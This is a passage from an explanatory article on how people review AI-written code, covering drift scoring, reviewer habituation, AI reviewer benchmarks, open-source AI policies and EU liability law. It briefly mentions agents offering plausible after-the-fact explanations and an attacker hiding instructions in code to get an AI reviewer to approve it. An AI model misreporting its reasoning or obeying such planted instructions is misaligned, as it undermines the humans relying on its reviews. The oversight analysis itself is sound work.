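This ranking favours common strategies, since few people would vote for one they had never seen. Explaining the author's intent did slightly better than self-review relative to how many people had seen each strategy (72% compared with 66%), and size limits did almost as well (61%). These figures don't measure whether reviewers caught more defects, and a strategy could make reviewing feel easier by giving people less reason to look closely.

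### The person who prompted the agent checks first

The person who asked for the change knows what they wanted, so at the online shop they can try an order of exactly 50 euros before a colleague spends time on the code. They also find out early if they can't explain a line. These checks take up some of the time that the agent saved.

But authors may share the agent's misunderstanding, and they usually want the change merged. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that the person overseeing an agent not be someone who benefits from approving its work. By that standard, an author's check is useful alongside a colleague's review but is a poor substitute for it.

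Meta has tried the substitute in a system from Maddila and colleagues that lets authors vouch for an agent's change. Nobody has attributed a defect to these changes. However, developers reverted 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes, even though the system was supposed to select changes that matched what the author wanted. Both rates are low, and the difference could be due to chance, since the paper gives no counts and only 78 authors a week were vouching for changes. Still, a revert rate nearly twice as high is a reason not to rely on the absence of attributed defects.

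### Agreeing on the plan and keeping the prompt

A colleague can also review what the code should do before it is written. Aviator, a company that sells tools for software teams, suggests reading an eight-line statement of intent instead of a 400-line change. For the shop, the statement might say that orders of 50 euros or more, after discounts, ship free. A colleague could correct a misunderstanding about discounts in a minute. Aviator offers no evidence that this reduces defects, but it could plausibly catch misread requirements, which ordinary tests often miss.

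Reviewing an agent's plan can't catch mistakes the agent makes afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do, so a good plan could make approvers less careful with the code. Plan review also goes against current habits. Developers in *Level Up!* tended to say that authors now discuss design less before submitting a change. Agents can build prototypes so quickly that some teams review the design and the code together.

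Keeping the prompt with the change helps the approver compare the two. Kent Beck, in *party of one for code review*, wants a check with the message, "You asked for X. This code does Y. Are you sure?" Meta's system does roughly this. One model infers the author's goals from the conversation with the agent. Another model, which isn't given that conversation, describes what the code does. A third step scores the difference, which the researchers call drift. If the author asked for free shipping at "50 or more" and the description says "above 50", the mismatch is easy to see.

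Engineers approved of 101 of the 112 goal summaries they rated. Authors who saw the drift score reduced drift by 5.76 points more, on a 100-point scale, than authors who didn't. But those who saw it had chosen to use the new interface, and one of the two statistical tests was not significant. The scoring was also much better at recognising a complete match or a complete failure than anything in between, and a one-word slip might well fall in between.

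### Giving approvers less to read

According to Duerschmid's textbook chapter *Modern Code Review*, people read a change from beginning to end mostly when it has fewer than 175 lines. With larger changes, they skim the easy files, look for the core of the change or break it into pieces. Limiting the size of changes should therefore lead people to read more of them in full.

An agent can easily split its work into smaller changes, but the approver has more pull requests to review and may lose sight of how they fit together. Suppose one change converts the shop's totals to cents and another adds the 50-euro free-shipping rule. Each looks fine alone, but together they make almost every order ship free. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all of it to the approver, which is probably a better way to size a pull request than a fixed number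 of lines.

Another option is to have people read only the risky changes, as Meta's RADAR system does. At the risk-model setting that Adams and colleagues use as an example, the riskiest 10% of changes include 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose approvers who read everything catch 39% of the changes that would cause incidents, the rate at which people fixed silent defects in the experiment with a coding agent. If they read only the riskiest 10%, they would have to catch 65% of the dangerous changes there to do equally well (0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39). That seems achievable, because they could spend up to ten times as long on each change. But only automated checks could then catch the other 40% of dangerous changes.

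It is harder to direct people to the risky parts within a change. *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026), from the programming-tool company JetBrains, argues that a language model's code looks equally confident throughout, so reviewers can't tell which parts were guesses. JetBrains worked with 17 practitioners on a design that marks each segment's risk. Meta already has a feature that highlights the lines most in need of attention. On 208 changes with known problems, the feature found only about 10% of the issues that human reviewers had raised, so an approver who read only the highlighted lines would miss most of the rest.

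### Tests that somebody else writes

A failing test alerts the approver to a problem, and the experiment with a coding agent suggested that it may also make them more careful with the next task. But the test has to be independent of the agent, because the agent might otherwise repeat its mistake in the test.

Stricter tests can expose many faults that ordinary ones miss. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) looked at results from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair real open-source software. Of 14,446 patches that passed the benchmark's tests, 18.6% failed a stricter set.

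Those stricter tests came from the official repair, which a team doesn't have when it is building something new. Someone has to write the tests from the requirements, and such tests can be too strict. After examining 90 of the patches in detail, Shen and colleagues judged that eight of the 60 marked wrong were correct. Most of the eight had failed because a test required a detail, such as the wording of a message, that nobody had asked for.

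### Keeping approvers alert

Reviewers seem to become more lenient with agents over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on particular lines. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell during that period. The agents' changes hadn't become smaller, so easier work doesn't obviously explain the shift.

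The researchers think the reviewers approved out of habit. However, the reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agent was reliable, or learned to give it tasks it could handle. Approval rates don't show whether reviewers are using good judgement or being careless. To find out, a team could plant known faults in some of the agent's changes and count how many the approver catches, while automatically blocking those changes from being merged. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving approvers who miss faults a break, a different task or more training.

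Planting faults also gives approvers prompt feedback, which they rarely get from real defects. But it adds reading, requires someone to invent realistic faults, and is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could misuse. Approvers may also learn to spot planted faults without getting better at finding real ones. The results are too imprecise for judging individuals, because someone who catches 12 of 20 planted faults could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%. A team could still combine its results to see whether its detection rate is falling.

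Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This should prevent anchoring on the AI's comments, and it leaves a record of what the person noticed alone. It takes longer, though, and Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people may dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI. Their proposals draw mostly on research in other fields, and they haven't tested them on code review.

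### An AI check before the human one

Shen and colleagues tested how well an AI reviewer can filter out faulty patches before a person sees them. They used 90 agent-written patches for Django, a Python web framework. All had passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, but the researchers ultimately labeled 55 wrong and 35 correct. Three Anthropic models reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The models could read the project and run their own tests.

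| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 | 2 | 4.4 cents |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 26 | 2 | 9.5 cents |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 | 2 | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 36 | 2 | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, medium | 33 | 3 | 2.7 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 | 3 | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 43 | 2 | 0.2 cents |
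| Haiku 5.5, medium | 35 | 7 | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 | 4 | 0.8 cents |

Each model accepted fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low, but Opus barely improved beyond medium. A team that already uses Opus at medium might do better to add a second model than to pay for more effort. Opus at medium rejected 29 wrong patches and Haiku at high rejected 27, with 22 in common. Rejecting every patch that either model rejected would therefore stop 34 wrong patches, compared with 30 for Opus at high, and would cost about 10 cents per patch instead of 12. But the difference of four patches could be chance, and the pair could reject as many as six correct patches instead of two.

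The rates of wrong acceptance may be overestimates. Opus 5.5, itself one of the models under test, judged that for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request didn't call for the behaviour that the failing test checked. Opus at high effort accepted 8 of the other 23, or 35%. Across all nine settings, the models described the defect in 111 of the 290 reviews in which they accepted a wrong patch. A person who knows the requirements could decide whether such a defect matters, so a team should show the approver an AI reviewer's findings even when the AI approves the patch.

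A model can also find many of the faults in its own code when asked to review it. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, had five models write security-sensitive code and used a mathematical solver to prove that some of it was vulnerable. They then asked each model to review its own vulnerable code for security, 89 pieces in all. The models flagged 70 of them (78.7%), with rates from 67% for GPT-4o to 100% for Mistral Large. Telling the models to write secure code helped much less, reducing the share of vulnerable code only from 64.8% to 60.8%. Six conventional analysis tools together missed 88 of 90 proven vulnerabilities, so an AI review could catch many that scanners miss.

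The 78.7% is not directly comparable with the figures for Django patches, because the models knew they were looking for security problems. The test also included no safe code, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. All five models are now old. Blain and Noiseux also founded a security company and used its tool to find the vulnerabilities.

### Why shared blind spots limit the gain

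A second reviewer adds most when it catches what the first one misses. Opus at medium and Haiku at high both missed the same 21 of the 55 wrong patches. If their misses had been independent, they would have shared about 13. Some patches were harder to judge, and models from the same company probably also learned from much of the same material.

Models that write code and models that review it can learn the same mistakes from training. Blain and Noiseux suggest that models often leave out a check for numbers that are too large because most of the C code on the internet omits it too. A model that learned to treat the omission as normal may not notice it in review. Remembering the correct fix didn't seem to help. When Opus appeared to rely on its memory of Django's official fix, it accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% otherwise. It may have approved patches because they resembled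 the fix it remembered, although the patches in those cases may also have been harder to judge.

A model from a different company may share fewer blind spots with the model that wrote the code, but it can't supply information that nobody gave it. If the programmer at the shop asks for free shipping on orders of "more than 50 euros", every model may correctly report that the code does what the request says, even if the shop's rule is "50 euros or more". The approver has to know the actual rule to catch the mistake.

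The first AI check may still be worth having even if it makes approvers less careful. Suppose an approver working alone would catch 39% of 100 wrong patches, leaving 61. Opus at medium would let 47 through, and the same approver would reduce those to 29. If the AI's approval made the person catch only 20%, 38 would remain. Even if the person approved everything unread, 47 would get through, fewer than the 61 without AI. These rates come from different tasks, and people may also miss the patches that an AI misses, but the calculation helps explain why some developers want to drop the human step.

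### Should people stop reading the code?

Organisations disagree about whether humans should review AI-written code. According to Newman and colleagues, the software company StrongDM tells its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans". The security organisation OWASP and the Debian operating system project require human review.

*The End of Code Review* makes the broadest case against mandatory human review. It argues that people approve AI-written code without examining it closely because it looks right and passes the tests, and that they can't keep up with it. The paper therefore proposes that independent agents check routine changes, while people handle high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. It also recommends requiring several models to agree, in case one misses something.

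Some of the paper's evidence is weaker than it looks. The paper cites agents' success on SWE-bench, a family of tests in which nearly a fifth of passing patches failed stricter checks. The overlap between Opus and Haiku suggests that agreement among models is less reassuring than it sounds. Companies that adopted agents also sent a larger share of changes back for revision, so people are not merely approving everything. The paper concedes that an attacker could hide instructions in code that persuade an AI reviewer to approve it, and that nobody has fully solved this problem.

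In *Human PR Review Is Next*, Martin (2026) describes working without reading any of the code. He writes the requirements himself, has agents turn them into tests, uses different models as reviewers, and then tries the finished software as a customer would. He admits that it "isn't safe to stop reading code" and that teams will lose a way of learning from one another. He argues that bugs matter less when an agent can fix them quickly. That may be true of a wrong shipping charge, which the shop can refund, but fixing the bug doesn't undo a leak of customers' addresses.

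One reply comes from David Poll, quoted in Conffab's *Code Review Is Not About Catching Bugs*, who says that tests show whether code does what its author intended, monitoring shows what the system is doing, and review checks whether the intention was right. Martin could answer that he checks the intention when he writes the requirements, but somebody still has to get every requirement right. Monitoring might show nothing unusual when the shop charges for shipping on an order of exactly 50 euros, because the sale goes through normally. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* also notes that it is hard to say how much testing is thorough enough.

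Others agree that machines should catch bugs but still want people to review code. In *What Is Code Review For?*, Glyph leaves logical errors to tests and common security problems to scanners, and gives reviewers other jobs. Beck wants to know whether the code is staying simple enough for people and agents to change. For example, tests wouldn't catch a second copy of the shipping rule in the mobile checkout. An AI reviewer could look for duplicates, but someone has to decide how much complexity the team will accept.

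A more practical objection came up when Jonathan Corbet posted a link to an article that called code review expensive and perhaps not very useful in the long run. One developer replied that he would accept this once AI could translate specifications into code reliably and consistently. *The End of Code Review* argues that agents are already good enough for most changes. Teams could test that on their own code by having people review a random sample of agent-approved changes before deciding to stop reading the rest.

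## Who is responsible when a defect gets through?

People and companies are responsible for a defect that gets through review, even if an AI wrote or checked the code. GitHub, EU law and most open-source projects with AI rules broadly agree on this. The two arrangements differ mainly in whether the responsible person understood the code. An author who used an AI reviewer at least wrote the faulty line, while someone who approved an agent's change could have stopped it but may never have known how it worked.

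### One wrong charge, four kinds of responsibility

Suppose the online shop has merged "more than 50", and a customer who spent exactly 50 euros complains about paying 4.90 euros for shipping. Asking who is responsible can mean at least four things:

- Who had the power to merge the change or stop it?
- Who has to answer to colleagues for it?
- Who is legally liable, and so has to compensate the customer or pay a fine?
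- Who knows the code well enough to explain the mistake?

If a programmer wrote the condition and an AI reviewer missed the error, the answers are fairly simple. The programmer merged the change, perhaps after a colleague approved it, and has to explain it to the team. The shop owes the customer a refund. The programmer can probably say why the error happened, for instance because they misremembered the rule, and can check whether they repeated it in the mobile checkout.

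The programmer's position is worse if they ignored an AI reviewer's comment flagging the condition, because the pull request then shows when they were warned. Programmers leave many AI comments unanswered, so many companies probably have records like this.

Now suppose a developer asked an agent for the free-shipping rule and a colleague approved the result. The shop still owes the refund. The colleague has to answer for approving the change and the developer for submitting it, but neither wrote the condition. The developer may have asked for free shipping "over 50 euros", or the agent may have misread a correct request or copied an outdated rule from elsewhere in the code. If the team kept the prompt, it can check what the developer asked for. It can also ask the agent, but the answer may be a plausible explanation made up afterwards.

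| | AI-checks-human | Human-checks-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Power to merge | The author or a colleague | The approver |
| Duty to answer to colleagues | The author and any colleague who approved | The approver and whoever assigned the task |
| Legal liability | Usually the company | Usually the company |
| Knowledge of the code | The author | Possibly nobody, until someone studies it |

The last row describes typical cases. A careful approver may learn an agent's code very well, and an author who accepted half a function from an assistant may not be able to explain that half.

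### How peer review spreads responsibility

*Accountability in Code Review* (Alami, Jensen and Ernst, 2025) examines accountability to colleagues, which it defines as the expectation that others will hold you responsible for what you do and ask you to justify it. The 16 software engineers interviewed gave four personal reasons for feeling accountable for their code: their own standards, professional integrity, pride and reputation.

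The researchers then brought together 23 freelance developers in four groups. Each group spent an hour reviewing code together and a second hour discussing reviews by ChatGPT 4. In the first hour, participants said that author and reviewer share accountability. One said that after approving a change, "I'm also on the line at that point, not just the author". Another said that with an AI reviewer, "I'll be the only person responsible".

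Alami and colleagues conclude that an AI reviewer disrupts the move from individual to shared accountability, because it can't answer for its review and the programmer has no colleague to impress or disappoint. Participants missed the human contact and didn't trust the model, although they generally thought its reviews were good. One said he might not adopt its suggestions unless the issue was very big, which may help explain why programmers act on fewer comments from AI reviewers than from people.

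At the shop, a human reviewer would share the blame for the wrong shipping charge with the author, but if the reviewer were an AI, the author would take all of it. It isn't obvious which arrangement leads to better code. One participant predicted "less accountability" with an AI reviewer because nobody's reputation is at stake. But an author who knows no colleague will look at the code might check it more carefully, and two people who share responsibility might each leave the checking to the other. The study recorded what participants said and didn't count defects.

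Its comparison also has weaknesses. The human review always came first and used code that one of the researchers had written, whereas ChatGPT reviewed the participants' own code. Some of the distrust was about the model's limits at the time, such as not being able to see the rest of the project. The main point probably still holds for newer models, since being more capable doesn't give them a reputation to lose.

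*Engagement in Code Review* (Alami et al., 2025), a follow-up study, found that engineers still feel accountable when the reviewer is an AI, but that this accountability becomes "individual and self-driven". They answered to their own professional standards instead of to the team. That may be enough for engineers with high standards, but it gives a team less influence over those who are careful mainly because colleagues are watching.

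*Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 developers at five companies about the next five years of code review. Almost all expected language models to take an active part, and they expected review to remain essential. The researchers' own forecast, which the survey did not measure, is that people risk losing understanding, accountability and trust in the long term.

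When an agent writes the code, the approver is responsible for defects just as any human reviewer is, but there may be no human author to share that responsibility. Reviewers therefore want to know whether a person takes responsibility for the change.

### Who does the work of understanding the code?

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* asked 239 practitioners what they require before they review an AI-written change in detail. They appear to be the same people Rahman and colleagues surveyed, so the two papers aren't independent evidence.

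The most common requirements were passing tests (66.5%) and a clear description (56.9%). But 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code, and 32.2% wanted an explicit statement of who owned it. Only 19.2% said they applied the same criteria whoever wrote the change. Rahman and colleagues' respondents also gave unclear ownership as a reason for pausing a review.

The paper uses the term "reviewability debt" for the work that an unprepared change leaves to its reviewer. Suppose a developer at the shop submits a 400-line change from an agent, with passing tests and a polished description, but can't say whether the 50-euro limit applies before or after discounts. The reviewer then has to find out. Technical debt, the future work caused by poorly built code, usually falls on the whole team later, while reviewability debt falls on the reviewer immediately. One respondent said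 it was unfair and unsustainable for an author to save ten minutes by giving the reviewer an hour of work.

Reviewers also respond to the effort they see. The researchers analysed 128 written answers about how the author's effort affects a review:

| What respondents described | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| AI use is acceptable if a person understands and answers for the change | 60.9% |
| They put more into a review when the author has put in effort | 57.0% |
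| They audit prompt-only changes instead of collaborating on them | 45.3% |
| They feel frustrated when authors pass work on to them | 43.0% |
| They apply the same standard whatever tool the author used | 17.2% |

Giving an author a verdict without an explanation may matter for future defects as well as the present one, because the author has less chance to learn the code.

A well-written description used to be some evidence that the author understood the change, but an agent can now produce one in seconds. Respondents put more weight on how authors behave during the review. When judging an AI-written change from a newcomer, 82.4% said a professional response to initial feedback was highly or extremely influential, compared with 23.4% for an active GitHub profile. Reviewers' questions can help test whether an author understands the change, but the author can paste them into the agent and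 send back its answers.

These are statements about what reviewers do, and the researchers didn't observe any reviews. They also recruited many respondents through open-source projects, where a contributor may be a stranger who never returns. In a company, the person who submitted the change will usually still be there next week, so ownership should be easier to establish.

### The rules in open-source projects

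Some projects have turned these expectations into formal rules. Hora and Robbes, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects. Of those policies, 78% permitted AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

Four well-known projects show the range of policies. *AI Coding Assistants* applies to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, has a "human in the loop" policy. In *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy*, Brooks (2025) sets out the rules adopted by the council of Fedora, a version of Linux. Zig's *Code of Conduct* governs work on the Zig programming language.

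| Project | AI-written code | Who answers for it | AI as a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Allowed | The person who submits it | An assistant may look for bugs but must not send reports itself |
| LLVM | Allowed if the contributor has read and reviewed it | The contributor | Bots may not post comments that no person has reviewed |
| Fedora | Allowed, with disclosure of substantial unedited AI content | The contributor, and whoever authorises its acceptance | May assist reviewers but not be the sole or final judge |
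| Zig | Banned | Not applicable | AI-written comments are banned too |

The Linux kernel rules make the submitter responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code and for the contribution as a whole. Contributors also add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The rules forbid AI agents to add this line because only humans can legally make that certification. The line doesn't certify that the code works.

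The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* also connects responsibility with knowledge. Contributors must understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. If they can't, maintainers may reject the work without reviewing it in detail. Maintainers can also ask for extra tests or give the change a lower priority than human-written work.

LLVM similarly expects contributors to answer questions about their work and discourages them from simply passing a maintainer's feedback to a language model. Under its "golden rule", the benefit of a contribution must outweigh the time maintainers spend reviewing it. According to LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, the project adopted the policy after a rise in AI-assisted nuisance contributions during 2025.

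LLVM is unusually strict about AI reviewers. Many teams let a bot comment on every pull request, but LLVM allows only opt-in tools that keep a person involved. This policy limits the false alarms authors have to read and makes a person responsible for each comment, but authors also miss correct warnings that no one had time to check.

Fedora's policy covers accepting code as well as submitting it. Brooks writes that final accountability for accepting a contribution rests with the person who authorises it, even if an automated system carries out the decision. If the shop adopted this rule and let a bot merge low-risk changes, whoever authorised the bot would have to answer for the wrong shipping charge. The team couldn't blame the software, but the person responsible may never have seen the change and could know even less about it than someone who read it badly.

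#### Why some projects refuse AI-written code

If contributors obey it, a ban keeps approvers from having to review code that no person wrote. Zig's ban even covers using language models to correct spelling. Such a ban can also discourage contributions, as Willison (2026) shows with the example of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, which Anthropic acquired in December 2025. Bun's developers use a lot of AI and keep their own version of Zig, which they changed to compile Bun four times as fast. They said they didn't plan to offer the change to Zig because of the ban. A Zig developer replied that the project wouldn't have accepted that change anyway, for reasons of language design.

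Other projects worry about who owns the code. QEMU, which makes software that imitates computer hardware, banned AI-generated contributions in 2025. It requires the same certificate of origin as the Linux kernel, in which contributors certify that they have the right to submit their code. QEMU's developers argued that contributors can't credibly certify this for AI output while there is no consensus about its licensing, whereas the kernel's policy lets contributors make that judgement and take responsibility for it. A change proposed in May 2026 would have relaxed QEMU's ban.

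None of these policies guarantees that contributors understand the code, because maintainers can only infer understanding from contributors' answers. There is also little evidence of how the policies affect defects. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study in which projects with explicit AI policies had more disclosure and richer review discussions, but neither measures how many defects get through.

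### What platforms and companies expect

GitHub's 2025 post *Code review in the age of AI* holds "the developer who hits 'Merge'" accountable when a model wrote part of the code. It describes the pull request as a social contract under which nothing ships until a person is willing to own it. It also tells developers that they are responsible for any code they commit, including code from an AI. By that standard, the developer at the shop who submitted the agent's change and the colleague who merged it would both be responsible for the same line.

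GitHub sells both a coding agent and an AI reviewer, so it has a commercial interest in customers accepting this responsibility, but projects that sell nothing have adopted similar principles. The principle has become harder to apply since September 2026, when GitHub began to let administrators count Copilot's approvals. The person who presses the button may now be the only human involved, and may reasonably give some weight to Copilot's approval.

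Company rules are harder to compare because most are internal. One engineer Chen and Stratton interviewed worked at a company that requires senior approval for AI-written code. If the experiment with a coding agent is a guide, such a rule should catch some defects, since advanced programmers fixed more of the silent defects than others did. It also gives the decision to someone secure enough to say no. But a senior developer who has to approve four AI-assisted changes a week from each of five colleagues has 20 extra reviews a week, and won't know from experience alone why the agent wrote a particular line.

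Some respondents in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* suggested assigning approval by subject instead of rank. Of the 171 usable proposals for team rules, 15.2% involved sending risky changes to someone with the relevant authority, such as a specialist for changes to permissions or a lawyer for sensitive wording. The person approving the merge is then more likely to know what the change should do. For example, a shipping rule might go to whoever runs the shop's promotions, who would know whether an order of exactly 50 euros ships free.

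### Is the approver there to take the blame?

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who operate automated systems can similarly absorb the blame when the system fails, protecting the technology and the organisations behind it. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of both emphasised the operators' errors, although the design of the automated systems had helped to confuse the operators.

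The argument can be applied to code review in four steps:

1. Many people and machines influence the result. At the shop, they include the company that trained the model, the manager who set the deadline, the developer who wrote the request, the agent and the approver.
2. When something goes wrong, people still look for an individual who was in control.
3. The approver is easy to find, because their name is on the merge, but they had only limited control over what the agent wrote.
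4. The approver therefore gets more of the blame than their control justifies, and the others get less.

The first step seems right. The second is partly a matter of workplace culture. Many software teams hold "blameless" reviews after a failure, where they ask how the process let the mistake through instead of whose fault it was. The rules that name a responsible person don't require punishing that person either, and may simply make sure that somebody checks.

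The third step is the most disputed. Unlike a pilot in mid-air, an approver can refuse to sign off. The Linux kernel's instruction not to submit what you can't defend relies on the same idea. On this view, someone who approves code they don't understand has made a choice and should answer for it, even if they had little influence over the agent.

This reply works only if approvers know that they don't understand the code, but participants in the experiment with a coding agent usually felt confident when they missed a defect. One could still blame such people for checking badly, but that is a different fault from knowingly approving code they couldn't judge.

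Refusing a change also has to be a realistic option. An approver with two hours a day for 30 changes has four minutes for each. In the same experiment, participants who caught a silent defect spent almost 11 minutes on average on a single small function, including the time to fix it. An approver who sent back everything they couldn't check in four minutes would hold up most of the team's work, and a manager might soon replace them with someone less strict.

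So how much blame the approver deserves depends on the conditions they worked under. Elish's argument doesn't excuse an approver who had the time, information and authority to refuse a change but merged it unread. If their employer gave them more changes than anyone could read and expected them to approve nearly all, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever set that workload.

Elish's argument is weaker when AI reviews a person's code, because the author decided what to write. Most AI reviewers don't approve changes, so an author who is tempted to blame the bot for passing one is treating a lack of comments as approval. The author has a better excuse if the company replaced human reviewers with a bot and told everyone to rely on it.

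### What EU law asks of manufacturers

A customer harmed by a defect will usually make a claim against the company, however colleagues there divide responsibility among themselves. Two EU laws adopted in 2024 make companies that sell software more clearly responsible for its defects, and neither exempts code that an AI wrote or checked.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. A person who suffers harm has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer therefore can't escape liability by showing that a person approved AI-written code, or that an AI reviewer found nothing wrong with human-written code.

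Review records could still matter in court. Under the directive, judges can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume that its product was defective if it doesn't comply. They can also presume a defect when a case is so technically complex that the injured person would have excessive difficulty proving one.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files, among other things. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the shop's customer would have to rely on contract or consumer law to get 4.90 euros back. If a similar error in an infusion pump's software gave a patient too much of a drug, the manufacturer could be liable for the injury.

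This law exempts volunteers who write open-source software outside any commercial activity. The Linux kernel project holds contributors fully responsible, but that is mainly a duty to the project and doesn't make a volunteer a manufacturer under the law. A company that builds the volunteer's code into a commercial product can still be liable for a defect in that code.

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for most software and devices that connect to other devices or networks. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product has had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to assess the security risks of their products, take care when they include other people's components,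 and deal with vulnerabilities throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years. The most serious breaches can lead to fines of up to 15 million euros or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Manufacturers will also have to release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. If an AI reviewer correctly reports a security hole and the programmer merges the change without reading the comment, an authority might argue that the company knew about it. The company could reply that nobody can investigate every comment from a tool that is often wrong. The Act has no provision on whether an unread comment counts as knowledge.

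Companies may find it difficult to recover these costs from the AI supplier. Standard contracts for software services commonly exclude promises that the output will be correct and limit the damages a customer can claim. It is also unclear whether a court would treat an agent's code as a component supplied by the AI company. These contracts can settle which of the two businesses pays, but under the Product Liability Directive they can't take away an injured person's claim against the manufacturer. The directive targets businesses in the supply chain, so the employee who merged the change wouldn't normally be the defendant, although their employer could still discipline them.
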